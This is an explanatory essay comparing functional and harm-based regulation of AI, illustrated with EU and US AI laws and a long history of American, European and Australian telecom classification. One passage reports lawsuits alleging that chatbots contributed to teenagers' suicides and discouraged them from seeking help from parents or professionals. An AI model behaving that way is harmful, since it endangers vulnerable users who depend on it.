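# Regulating AI by What a System Does or by the Harm It Causes

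## What does it mean to regulate AI by function or by harm?

Some laws on artificial intelligence use *functional classification*, which assigns legal duties by the kind of task or service a system performs. They set rules for all systems of a given type, such as hiring tools, search engines or companion chatbots. Others use *harm-based rules*, in which a duty or sanction depends on a defined harm, such as discrimination or abusive sexual images, whatever kind of system causes it.

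Regulating by function and regulating by harm are both far older than AI. Licensing rules for pharmacists are based on function, because the work itself requires a licence, which pharmacists must have before they serve any customers. Compensation for accidents is based on harm, so anyone who carelessly knocks down a pedestrian owes compensation, whether they were driving a lorry or riding a bicycle.

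*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts the number of AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025 at more than 1,200, of which almost 150 became law. It sorts such legislation by the harm it addresses into six groups, from disinformation to psychological injury, and sensibly advises lawmakers to name the harm before choosing a remedy. But naming the harm does not determine how a law works. Nearly every AI law is motivated by some harm, including laws that operate entirely by listing types of system. To tell whether a law regulates by function or by harm, one has to examine the separate parts of the statute.

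### Scope, duty and sanction trigger

Lawmakers can use function or harm to define any of three parts of a statute. The *scope* is who and what the statute covers. The *duty* is what those people must do or not do. The *sanction trigger* is the event that leads to a penalty or makes someone liable to pay.

Road law shows that a rule's scope, its requirements and the event that triggers liability can vary separately. A speed limit covers drivers, requires them to stay under fifty, and penalises them for going faster even on an empty road. The offence of causing death by careless driving covers the same drivers, but its trigger is a death. If it covered everybody and any injury could trigger it, it would roughly match the ordinary law of negligence.

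AI statutes also combine function and harm. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in May 2024, defined its scope by function. It covered "high-risk" systems, roughly those that help to decide matters such as jobs, loans or housing. It required developers to use reasonable care against a harm, algorithmic discrimination. California's SB 243 also defines its scope by function, since it covers AI companions, but the motive for the law is psychological injury.

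The European Union uses a more complex mixture. Its AI Act of 2024, which sets common rules for AI across the member states, divides responsibility between two parties, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system for professional activity. When an employer buys a CV-screening tool, the employer is the deployer and the software firm is the provider.

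In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose, which is a functional test. A provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. This second test depends on the harmful output, and it covers an ordinary image generator not sold for that purpose. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material.

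Even the outcome test can catch a provider before anyone has made an image of a real victim, because marketing an unguarded system is itself the breach. A duty defined by harm can therefore apply before the harm occurs, so the choice between function and harm should be kept separate from the distinction between ex ante and ex post rules, which often comes up alongside it. *Ex ante* rules, such as licensing and pre-release testing, impose duties before any harm occurs. *Ex post* rules attach consequences afterwards, as when a platform must take down an image or report an incident. Tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured, belongs partly to both, since the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out. Functional laws tend to be ex ante and harm-based laws ex post.

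### One chatbot, three conversations

The difference is clearest for a product that fits no category well. A *general-purpose model* is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a *general-purpose system* is a product built on such a model. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute this breadth to how the models are trained. Developers of older, task-specific tools start from a task, collect examples with known answers and train a system to reproduce those answers. Developers of a general-purpose language model train it to fill in missing words across a vast body of text, and the resulting representation of language is useful for tasks nobody specified.

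Suppose a company sells a chatbot built on such a model. A recruiter pastes in forty CVs and asks for a ranking. A patient describes a spreading rash and asks whether it can wait until next week. A sixteen-year-old writes that she wants to die. All three are using the same model through the same interface.

Under a purely functional law, the legislature would define *service categories*, legal types of service that each carry their own duties. The seller of a recruitment tool might have to test before release whether it rejects one sex or ethnic group more often than another, keep records, and leave the final decision to a person. The seller of a medical advice tool might have to submit evidence of accuracy and wait for approval. The operator of a companion service might need a procedure for recognising talk of suicide and directing the user to a crisis line.

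Under a law that regulates AI by function, when something goes wrong, the regulator checks whether the company took the required steps. A company that skipped the bias test on its hiring tool is fined even if the tool ranked applicants fairly. If the company completed every step, it has not broken this law, even if the tool ranked every woman over fifty last. The law gives a rejected applicant no remedy, though another law might.

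All of this depends on which category the chatbot is in. The company usually decides that first, a practice known as *self-classification*, and it will probably say that its chatbot is a general assistant and belongs in none. Under the AI Act, classification depends on the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider specifies in instructions, marketing and technical documents. A provider could therefore try to avoid the heaviest duties by describing its product vaguely. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a company whose advertisements show recruiters using its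 system. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations.

Classification is one difficulty, and another is that the duties themselves assume a known task. As Wang and colleagues explain, an evaluator can check a task-specific hiring model against a *holdout set*, data that the developers kept out of training and for which they know the right answers. The range of inputs is limited, and another evaluator can repeat the test. The chatbot has no single task to score. Its results on general benchmarks are weak evidence about how it ranks CVs, and they may change with the wording of the recruiter's prompt or with later adjustment of the model. A duty to test a system before selling it is therefore less clear for the chatbot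 than for the hiring model.

A purely harm-based law would require almost nothing specific of the company in advance. The company would not have to choose a category or seek approval, and would take whatever precautions the fear of liability made worthwhile. Afterwards, the rejected applicant could sue for discrimination, the patient for an infection that went untreated on bad advice, and the girl's parents for her death. They could bring these claims whether the company had called its product a recruiter, a doctor or a friend, and however simple the software was. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) stresses that even a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, can discriminate severely in credit or hiring.

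Each claimant would struggle to win, though. The applicant may never learn that software ranked her. If she does, she must show that the ranking was unfair, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another. The patient has the most conventional case, with a bodily injury and a written record of the advice, but must still prove that seeing a doctor earlier would have prevented the damage.

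Families in the United States have already brought cases like the parents', suing chatbot companies over products that they allege contributed to teenagers' suicides and discouraged users from seeking help from parents or professionals. Such claims can be hard to prove, because many things influence a young person's state of mind and the companies often hold the behavioural data a claimant would need. Claimants must also decide whom to sue. Courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm, and Wang and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose model will find many of its eventual uses hard or impossible to foresee. The law is therefore generally reluctant to hold the developer liable for harm from those uses.

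Neither a purely functional law nor a purely harm-based one handles all three conversations well. The functional law works best for the CVs, because victims of a biased ranking rarely know enough to complain and only a test in advance is likely to find the problem. It works worst for the teenager, who was using a general assistant and had not signed up for counselling. The harm-based law covers her case without any dispute over how to classify the system, but only after her death.

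### What critics hold against each

Critics of functional categories object that they go out of date. Legislators regulate a type of system because they expect it to cause a certain harm and can identify it in advance. When products change, the rule becomes *under-inclusive*, missing systems that cause the same harm by other means, and *over-inclusive*, burdening systems that do not cause it.

The classic reason legal categories stop fitting the services they cover is *convergence*, in which services once delivered separately come to share one network or product. Telephone calls and television once reached the home over different wires from different companies, so a law could treat them as different industries. Once one cable carried both, companies selling nearly identical services could face different rules. A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case, since the same product is both a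 recruiter's tool and a teenager's confidant. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) concludes that legislators should revise or abandon a legal boundary once it no longer reflects real differences in control or responsibility. This is good advice, but legislatures are slow to follow it.

Companies can also deliberately make a regulatory category outdated. Wang and colleagues describe how, after the EU regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. This gave them crops with similar commercial traits that fell outside the rules, although the mutated crops may be just as risky or more so. Those rules were based on a technique, which is easier to change than a function. A company can't as easily stop its hiring tool from being used for hiring, though it can stop describing it as a hiring tool.

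For this reason Wang and colleagues urge regulators to choose their targets by "function" and "consequences" and to use technical measures, such as the computing power used for training, only in narrow circumstances. This advice leaves open what to do when function and harm lead to different rules, as they do for the chatbot.

The opposite complaint about harm-based rules is that they act late and are vague. Lateness matters most when the damage is irreversible or spreads quickly, as in Curl and Rozenshtein's example of a viral deepfake in the last days of an election. It also determines who pays first. Companies bear the initial cost of complying with rules in advance and usually pass it on to customers, whereas under a purely ex post rule the victim bears the loss until a slow and uncertain legal process ends. Vagueness is a problem for companies too, since an engineer cannot tell from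 a duty to take "reasonable care" against discrimination which tests to run. But vagueness also lets a court apply the duty to products that did not exist when legislators wrote it, and a more detailed rule would cover fewer of them.

### Risk-based is a different idea

Many governments call their approach to AI "risk-based", which sounds like it means harm-based. Article 3 of the AI Act does define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A reader might therefore expect regulators to estimate how likely each system is to hurt somebody and how badly.

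The Act mostly works differently. A *high-risk system* is one subject to the Act's fullest set of requirements, and the Commission's draft guidelines describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, or it can fall within a use case listed in Annex III of the Act. The legislature weighed the probability and severity of harm when it drew up the list, but a provider consulting it mainly has to ask what its system is for.

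Hiring tools show how regulation by function works. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the danger of perpetuating historical discrimination as a reason for the employment category, and lists automated job-matching and ranking tools as examples. A vendor of a ranking tool has the same duties whether or not the tool has ever disadvantaged anyone. Harm still matters to some degree, because providers of listed systems can claim an exemption where there is no significant risk of it. But in a worked example about a tool that evaluates job candidates, the Commission rules out the exemption because the tool's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see, a reason that concerns the tool's role in hiring and requires no evidence that it harmed anyone.

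A risk tier may be only a list of functions, so it can also leave out something dangerous. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2024) sets out the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and border control. None of them plainly covers a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager, though the Act's separate ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of minors might reach some cases.

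Other governments have meant something closer to regulation by harm. Park quotes a 2023 British policy paper that rejected assigning risk levels to whole sectors or technologies and promised to "regulate based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications". Park contrasts *horizontal* regulation, one law for all AI, with *context-specific* regulation, which adapts the rules to each use. This is separate from the choice between function and harm, since a horizontal law can consist of functional categories, as much of the AI Act does, and a context-specific regulator can wait for injuries before acting.

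### Three records and their limits

Arguments about which approach will last are largely predictions, so it helps to look at how older laws fared when technology changed. American telecom law is the longest record of what happens to functional categories as technologies converge. It divided communications into service categories with very different duties, and regulators and courts then spent decades deciding where internet services belonged. The parallel with AI is weakest on authorship and injury. Network operators mostly carry messages that other people write, whereas a chatbot composes its own. Much of telecom law also concerned prices and access to networks, so it offers little guidance on bodily or psychological injury.

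The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the processing of personal data whatever the technique, an approach lawyers call *technology neutrality*. It has no category for generative AI, but regulators have had to apply it there anyway, so it is a good test of whether general wording can cover a technology its drafters didn't plan for. It is a poorer test of harm-based rules, because its scope depends on an activity, the handling of personal data. For example, a company could handle the data of the patient with the rash properly and still give her disastrous advice.

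The AI Act is the closest comparison and the only one of the three written for AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that legislators began with uses and, during negotiations, added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by capability. The Act is also the youngest of the three, and the European Union has postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. No provider has yet had to comply with those duties, so the Act's record on high-risk systems so far consists of drafting, guidance and amendment.

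## What happened to American telecom categories when services converged?

In the 1960s American companies began to sell data processing over telephone lines, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide whether they should follow the same rules as telephone companies. Telephone companies were *common carriers*, which must serve the public at fair prices and without favouring some customers over others. Congress borrowed this status from railways and public utilities when it passed the Communications Act of 1934.

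The FCC opened its first inquiry into converging services in 1966. A second inquiry led to the 1980 rules known as *Computer II*, which split services into two kinds. *Basic service* was pure transmission, as in a telephone call, where computers might convert the caller's voice into electronic form and back but did nothing else to it. *Enhanced service* used computers to act on the customer's information, for example by storing it or by translating between networks with different data formats. The FCC kept basic service under common-carrier rules. It exempted enhanced service, even over telephone wires, because it did not want to impose those rules on a "fast-moving, competitive market". It distinguished the two by how the customer perceives the service offered, as the Supreme Court noted in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005).

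Congress wrote nearly the same split into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, under new names. The definitions now stand in the U.S. Code, and more than two decades of litigation have turned on a few of their words:

- *Telecommunications* is the transmission of information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content of the information".
- A *telecommunications service* is the offering of telecommunications to the public for a fee, "regardless of the facilities used".
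- An *information service* is the offering of a "capability" to do any of eight things by means of telecommunications: "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information".

Congress defined both categories only by what a service does, regardless of whether it runs over wire, cable or radio. Any later problems with the categories therefore did not arise because Congress had named a technology that became obsolete.

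### The duties that came with the label

Once the FCC classified a service as telecommunications, its provider became a common carrier under Title II of the 1934 Act. The provider's duties included charging just and reasonable rates, designing its network so that other carriers could connect to it, and paying into the universal service fund, which subsidises service for people and places that the market would serve poorly. Privacy duties also depended on the classification. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, supported a later attempt to reclassify broadband because it expected the change to bring data-protection duties and probably end sales of location data without consent.

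Information service providers had none of these duties automatically. The FCC could still impose some rules on them under Title I, the Act's general provisions, using a power called *ancillary jurisdiction*. This power lets the agency regulate interstate communication where doing so reasonably supports another task Congress has given it. It is much weaker than the FCC's authority under Title II.

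The definition of a telecommunications service set the scope of many unrelated duties. An official who wanted broadband companies to protect their customers' data had, in practice, to argue that broadband was pure transmission, a question that has nothing to do with privacy. Congress did direct the FCC to waive, or *forbear* from applying, a Title II duty if it finds that the public interest requires this. But forbearance can only remove duties from a service that is already classified as telecommunications.

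### Broadband under two labels

The categories fitted dial-up internet access well. More than 90 per cent of households that were online in the late 1990s used it, according to the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The customer's modem placed an ordinary call over the local phone company's line to an internet provider, which connected the call to the internet. The phone company was a common carrier. The internet provider, which typically owned no lines, sold an information service, as the FCC confirmed in 1998. That year the FCC also classified DSL, a faster way to send data over phone lines, as a telecommunications service. No commenter disagreed, because DSL as the FCC described it carried data only to the internet provider and did not include internet access.

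Cable companies upset this arrangement by selling the line and the internet access together. In 2000 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that this combined product included a telecommunications service. In March 2002 the FCC decided that it was entirely an information service, because the customer was buying "a single, integrated service" in which transmission was only a means of getting online. The statute gave little guidance. The Justice Department conceded in its *Brand X* brief that the Act does not mention cable modem service.

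The service had changed, since one company now sold what two had sold before. Yet until 2005, common-carrier duties applied to a phone company's DSL line but not to a cable company's broadband line. That year the FCC moved the phone companies' broadband into the information category as well.

By then the cable ruling had reached the Supreme Court as *Brand X*, a dispute over what a cable company "offers". The majority accepted the FCC's view that customers perceive one finished product. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared* (2005), a law firm's summary, gives the majority's comparison: the parts of the service fit together like the components of a car, whereas pizza and pizza delivery are separable. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the company plainly offered the transmission too. The Quello Center, a communications policy institute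 at Michigan State University, quotes his comparison with a shop that sells puppies only with leashes, where "a leashed puppy is still a puppy". Both sides claimed to describe the service as the customer sees it, but they reached opposite answers.

The majority upheld the FCC's reading as a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, without holding that it was the best one. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts then had to accept such interpretations even if they would have read the statute differently. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, thought the decision was within the FCC's authority "though perhaps just barely". The Court added that an agency may change its interpretation, for instance after a change of administration, as long as it explains why.

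The FCC soon had a reason to change the label, because it wanted to impose *net neutrality*, the principle that a broadband company should not block, slow down or favour particular websites and services. It first tried to do so without changing the label, through a 2008 order against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing and then through general rules in 2010. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that reviews many federal agencies, rejected both. In the second case, decided in 2014, it held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers, so the FCC would have to change the label to impose them on broadband companies.

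The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and imposed net neutrality rules in 2015, under President Obama. It voted to undo this in late 2017, under President Trump, in an order published in 2018. It reclassified broadband again in April 2024, under President Biden. The D.C. Circuit had upheld both the 2015 and 2018 orders because, under *Chevron*, each was a permissible reading of the same statutory text.

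The FCC restored broadband's 2002 label in 2018 and dropped it again in 2024, although households were buying essentially the same service from the same companies throughout. The majority at the FCC had changed each time, and with it the policy on net neutrality. The FCC argued in 2024 that customers now see broadband mainly as a conduit to other companies' services, such as Netflix or Google. That is a respectable reason for abandoning the 2002 label, but it can't explain the two reversals.

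The Title II label also fit the purpose of the FCC's 2024 order poorly. To get a few rules against blocking and slowing traffic, the FCC had to adopt the entire legal status, and it waived what the government itself called "the bulk" of Title II's requirements, including rate regulation.

The FCC's 2024 net neutrality order never took effect. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* and told courts to decide for themselves what statutes mean. The Sixth Circuit suspended the order in August and struck it down on 2 January 2025, ruling that broadband companies offer only an information service. The judges relied on the statute's phrase "offering of a capability". They reasoned that a provider needn't process or store any information itself if it gives customers the ability to retrieve what is on other companies' servers, as broadband obviously does.

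The FCC objected that the same reasoning would make telephone service an information service, because a telephone also lets people obtain information from someone else. The court replied that "information" in the statute means knowledge in some recorded form, such as data on a computer, and that a phone company only transmits what a speaker creates in the moment. This distinction is coherent, but it is an odd basis for a rule about blocking websites.

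Mobile internet falls under a separate 1993 provision, which makes a mobile service a common carrier if it connects with "the public switched network". The FCC wanted to read this phrase as including internet addresses as well as telephone numbers, but the court held that "the" refers to a single network, which in 1993 meant the telephone system. Mobile broadband is therefore a "private mobile service", the same legal category as a trucking company's dispatch radio.

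The 2025 decision changed neither broadband service nor the classification in effect, because the 2024 order was already suspended. It did shift the power to decide that classification from the FCC to the courts. Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185* page records that the full court declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and that in August the public interest groups that had defended the rules said they would not go to the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) notes that Congress could still settle the question by amending the Act.

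States can act too, because the information-service label limits the FCC's power to override them as well as its power to regulate. California and Washington already apply net neutrality rules to all broadband providers in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*. New York requires providers to offer cheaper plans to people with low incomes, and a federal appeals court has upheld that law. A company that won the lighter federal label may therefore face several sets of state rules instead.

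### Internet telephony and the failed emergency calls

*Voice over internet protocol* (VoIP) carries telephone calls as data over an internet connection. In the early 2000s, companies such as Vonage sold it as a replacement for the home telephone. Customers used it as a phone, which suggested it was a telecommunications service, but it ran as an application over the internet, which suggested it was an information service. In 2004 the FCC asked for public comments on how to regulate it, including whether emergency-call rules should apply.

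Early VoIP services often didn't properly connect calls to 911, the American emergency number. In early 2005 a Houston teenager, Joyce John, could not reach 911 from her family's Vonage phone. Urgent Communications' *Public safety gets its wish* reports that many in the industry thought this was when opinion began to turn against VoIP companies. In May a Florida woman told the FCC's commissioners that she had been unable to reach 911 on Vonage when her three-month-old daughter stopped breathing. She ran to a neighbour's house to call, but the child died. According to Converge Digest's *FCC Issues VoIP E911 Order* (2005), the commissioners voted 4–0 at the same meeting to require VoIP companies to provide emergency calling.

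The FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) covers "interconnected" VoIP, which the agency defined as a service that allows two-way conversation in real time, needs a broadband connection and compatible equipment, and lets users both receive calls from the ordinary telephone network and make calls to it. Companies had to send every 911 call to the right local emergency centre, with a call-back number and the customer's registered address. They had 120 days from the order's effective date to comply, a deadline the FCC admitted was aggressive.

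The FCC did not decide whether VoIP was a telecommunications service or an information service, and concluded that it could act either way. It relied mainly on Title I and on the 1934 Act's goal of "promoting safety of life and property". It also used its power over telephone numbers, which include 911.

The deaths and near-misses determined which duty the FCC imposed and how quickly, but the rule itself is functional rather than harm-based. It applies to services that work like a telephone, and a company that fails to route the calls is in breach even if nobody is hurt.

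The FCC's reasoning here resembles the 1980 test because it again asked what customers think the product is, but this time with only the 911 duty in mind. Customers will reasonably expect 911 to work on a service that does nearly everything a telephone does, and no commissioner disagreed. The Supreme Court, by contrast, had divided over whether customers perceive one integrated product or two separate ones.

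The FCC then extended other duties to interconnected VoIP providers in stages. In 2005 it required them to assist with lawful wiretaps. That year Urgent Communications reported one commentator's concern that the 911 ruling could set a precedent for charging VoIP companies other fees, such as universal service contributions. The FCC required those contributions in 2006. In 2007 it added duties on customer privacy, disability access and letting customers keep their numbers when they switch companies. In 2009 it required providers to give notice before shutting down a service, and in 2012 it required them to report major outages.

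Congress also classified services by function, and used each classification for a limited purpose. In 2010 it created the category "advanced communications services", covering VoIP, electronic messaging and video conferencing, for disability access rules. It defined "interconnected VoIP service" by reference to the FCC's regulation, as amended from time to time, so the definition can change without a new statute. In 2023 it expanded "advanced communications services" to include any audio or video service that prisoners use to talk to people outside, "regardless of technology used".

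The piecemeal approach delayed 911 rules for VoIP and left gaps in them. The FCC had asked about 911 for VoIP in a notice more than a year before the Florida death. Its 2005 definition left out services that could call ordinary telephones but not receive calls from them, and the FCC did not extend 911 duties to those services until 2019.

The missing label also made it harder for VoIP companies to deliver 911 calls, which required access to emergency networks that the local phone companies controlled. RCR Wireless News' *VoIP carriers must offer E911* notes that the phone companies had to give access to other telecommunications carriers, but not to VoIP companies that considered themselves information services. The FCC pointed out that VoIP companies could buy the connection from an intermediary with carrier status. Congress gave VoIP companies a direct right of access in 2008.

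More than twenty years after the first order, the classification of VoIP is still in dispute, and it matters more as the old telephone network closes down. In October 2025 the FCC proposed ending, by the end of 2028, some of the older duties of local phone companies to connect with rivals, and replacing them with rules for internet-based networks. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes Major Overhaul of Interconnection Rules* calls VoIP's classification the "linchpin" of this transition.

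Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argues that the FCC must classify VoIP as telecommunications or lose all authority over voice calls. In support, it cites the Sixth Circuit's broadband decision, which contrasted broadband with voice service that "merely transmits". NTCA (2026), which represents rural broadband companies, wants the same classification with light rules. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, petitioned the FCC in May 2026 to "act swiftly" on the classification, according to Mondaq's *VoIP, Title II, and the Briar Patch*.

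Not all consumer advocates support classifying all VoIP as telecommunications. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) warns that doing so could weaken the means of holding companies accountable for carrying fraudulent calls. Part of the background is that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has no power under its main statute over common carriers when they act as common carriers. Classifying a service as telecommunications can therefore add duties under one regulator while removing the service from another's authority.

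### The case against "stovepipes"

Critics of this system call its categories "stovepipes" because each is a separate vertical channel with its own rules. The 1934 Act has one title for telephone companies, another for broadcasting and other radio services, and a third for cable television, but almost no rules for information services. Randolph May's *Why Stovepipe Regulation No Longer Works* (2006) is the best-known statement of the complaint. May, a former FCC lawyer then at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a pro-market think tank, argued that after convergence, rules based on a service's technical and functional features treat close competitors differently for no good reason. He wanted regulators to look instead at whether a company has *market power*, the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing its customers.

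The years when cable and DSL were under different rules are good evidence for the first half of this argument, as is the litigation over whether transmission was a separate service or an integrated part of internet access.

In 2005 the foundation brought together academics and former officials to draft a replacement, the Digital Age Communications Act, and Senator Jim DeMint introduced a version of it in December. The drafters proposed replacing the service categories with one general prohibition on unfair methods of competition, modelled on the Federal Trade Commission's statute. The FCC would mostly decide complaints after the event, case by case, using the methods of competition law. It could make rules in advance only if it met a high standard of proof. Congress did not pass the bill. Other reformers preferred to regulate each layer of a network separately, or to copy the broader definitions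 that Europe had adopted.

The proposal still had a functional scope, since it applied to companies that provide electronic communications, but its duty and trigger would both have depended on harm to competition and consumers. In net neutrality cases, regulators would no longer have had to decide whether broadband is pure transmission. When Comcast interfered with file-sharing, the FCC could have asked directly whether the company had the power to damage rival services and whether customers were harmed. That is a better question, but it might not have been quicker to answer, because competition cases involve long disputes over market definition, and a small company with a complaint may run out of money before the case ends.

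The proposal's weak point is emergency calls. Vonage was a newcomer competing against established phone companies and had no market power to abuse. A family that could not reach an ambulance suffered a serious harm, but not one that competition law is designed to detect. Customers might eventually have moved to safer services once enough of them learned of the problem. A general competition standard would have needed a separate safety rule, and somebody would have had to decide which services that rule covered.

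Defenders of the categories have a good example in the early internet. The distinction the FCC drew in 1980 kept online services out of common-carrier regulation for decades, and companies could rely on it. A dial-up provider in 1998 did not need lawyers to know whether it had to file its prices with the government. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit observed that treating broadband providers as outside Title II had been the rule for "all but three of the last twenty-eight years". Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, has credited the light-touch approach with providing a stable framework in which the internet flourished.

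Carr and the Sixth Circuit give the information-service label too much credit for the internet's early growth. Dial-up providers could reach their customers only over phone lines, and the phone companies that owned those lines had common-carrier duties. The early internet therefore depended on strict rules for phone lines as well as light regulation of internet service. This division worked as long as different companies provided the two, but cable companies then combined them. Carr and the Sixth Circuit were also arguing against net neutrality rules, so they had reason to stress the benefits of light regulation, and the internet's growth in those years does not prove that the legal category caused it.

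### Was the fault in the function or in the label?

In 2024 the FCC defined broadband by its function, as a service sold to the mass market that lets customers exchange data with substantially all points on the internet. The parties to the broadband litigation did not dispute that companies like Comcast and Verizon met this definition. They argued over whether the same service also met a much more abstract definition, written with telephone calls in mind, because the FCC's power to impose net neutrality rules depended on it. If Congress had attached a net neutrality duty directly to internet access, as California did, the older definition would have been irrelevant. Opponents might still have challenged such a law, and a later Congress could have repealed it, but the argument would have been about net neutrality itself.

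VoIP supports the same conclusion. The FCC and Congress gave it emergency, privacy and disability duties without assigning it a general label, and each duty had a scope suited to its purpose. Most of the trouble therefore came from making one classification decide everything. A classification mistake that affects only one duty can be fixed by changing that duty. But when the mistake affects prices, privacy, interconnection and the division of power between federal and state governments, every interested party has a reason to fight over the definition, and a correction in one area disturbs the others.

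Unbundling regulatory duties doesn't remove the difficulty of classifying services by function. Narrow definitions written for a specific purpose led to both the gap for outbound-only VoIP calls and the ruling that put a smartphone's internet connection in the same category as dispatch radios. Such definitions also become outdated, though they do less damage when they fail. Someone must also have the authority to add each new duty. The FCC could use Title I for emergency calls because Congress had made public safety part of its job and because 911 did not amount to common carriage. The FCC lost in court when it used the same power for net neutrality.

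## Did broader telecom categories work better in Europe and Australia?

Some American reformers wanted to keep classifying communications services by function, but with fewer, broader categories that new products would be more likely to fit. The European Union adopted categories of this kind in 2002 and widened them in 2018. Australian officials spent years considering a similar change.

### Regulating by layer

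The most developed American proposal was the *layered model*, which borrows its categories from network engineering. Engineers describe a network as a stack of layers, each relying on the one beneath it. When someone streams a film, the physical layer is the cable or radio link to the house. The logical layer is the addressing and routing that get the data to the right place, the application layer is the streaming program, and the content layer is the film.

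Werbach (2000) drew on his time as an FCC lawyer to propose organising communications law around such layers in *A Layered Model for Internet Policy*. Whitt (2004) developed the idea for MCI, a long-distance and internet company, in *A Horizontal Leap Forward*. Regulators would apply the same rules to every company at a given layer, whatever industry it came from. Cable and DSL lines both belong to the physical layer, so under this model the FCC could not have kept common-carrier duties on one and exempted the other, as it did until 2005. Douglas Sicker and Joshua Mindel, who published their own version in 2002, saw this equal treatment as the model's main advantage.

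The economist Martin Fransman objected that the model was essentially static because it doesn't explain how or why networks change. Yoo (2013), in *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy*, gives examples of technologies that already strain it, including WiFi routers, wireless broadband and security systems built into the network. He warned that a legal mandate based on layers could keep the network from evolving beyond its existing design.

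Critics also expected companies to move to whichever layer had the lightest rules. *Up, Down, Across*, a critique from the free-market advocacy group FreedomWorks, notes that Whitt reserved most regulation for the physical layer. An internet calling app offers roughly the same service as a phone company without owning any lines. If the law puts nearly all duties on line owners, the app's provider avoids even duties that have little to do with lines, such as connecting emergency calls. Software also increasingly does work that once needed dedicated equipment, which gives companies more freedom to choose their layer.

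The model works worst for *vertically integrated* companies, which operate at several layers. Whitt would have banned or severely restricted vertical integration. The New Millennium Research Council, a policy group, replied in 2004 that companies may have sound technical and economic reasons for combining layers, and that a company confined to the physical layer might earn too little to pay for upgrades. Sicker and Mindel were more worried that dominant companies would use control of several layers to shut out rivals. That danger is real, but it comes from dominance, and a small company that sells both a line and an app poses little of it.

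Most of these objections, like most of the promised benefits, were predictions. The debate peaked between 2002 and 2006, and few participants later checked how layered rules had worked anywhere. Yao-kuo Chiang, who reviewed reforms in Malaysia, Britain and Taiwan in 2013, concluded that layers help officials analyse an industry but would fail as the basis for regulating it.

### Australia's standard telephone service

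Australian officials had a practical reason to find layers attractive. Many of the country's consumer protections depended on a category called the "standard telephone service", which legislators designed for an industry in which one company ran the network and sold calls over it. In 2011 the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the industry's regulator, cited this category as an example in a report on "broken concepts" in communications law.

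The report raised concerns about internet calling (VoIP). Providers were often based overseas and had no network of their own, and their services often lacked the characteristics of a standard telephone service. They might therefore have had no duty to let customers call triple zero (000), Australia's emergency number. A household that replaced its old phone with an internet one could lose this legal protection without knowing it, though it might still need an ambulance. The United States had a similar gap until the FCC wrote a rule that covered only emergency calls. Many Australian protections relied on the standard telephone service category, so its decline weakened all of them.

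Australia's regulator favoured a layered approach, and in 2017 a government review recommended that its remit cover every layer from infrastructure to content, as well as devices. A wider remit determines which companies the regulator may supervise, but not which of them must connect emergency calls. In 2018 Australian law still relied mainly on the older categories. Australia's experience is therefore good evidence against leaving safety duties in an outdated category, but it hardly tests the layered model.

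### Europe's "conveyance of signals"

The European Union put a broader category into law in its 2002 Framework Directive. Legislators reasoned that convergence called for one set of rules for all transmission networks and services, separate from the rules on content. The directive defined an *electronic communications service* as one "normally provided for remuneration" that consists "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on electronic communications networks. The definition excluded services that provide content or exercise editorial control over it.

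Europe's broader category worked well for network operators. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, gave internet access as an example of a covered service, so European courts did not have to repeat the American argument in *Brand X* over whether a cable company offers transmission. The difficult cases involved services that other companies ran on top of the network. The EU's Court of Justice decided two of them in June 2019.

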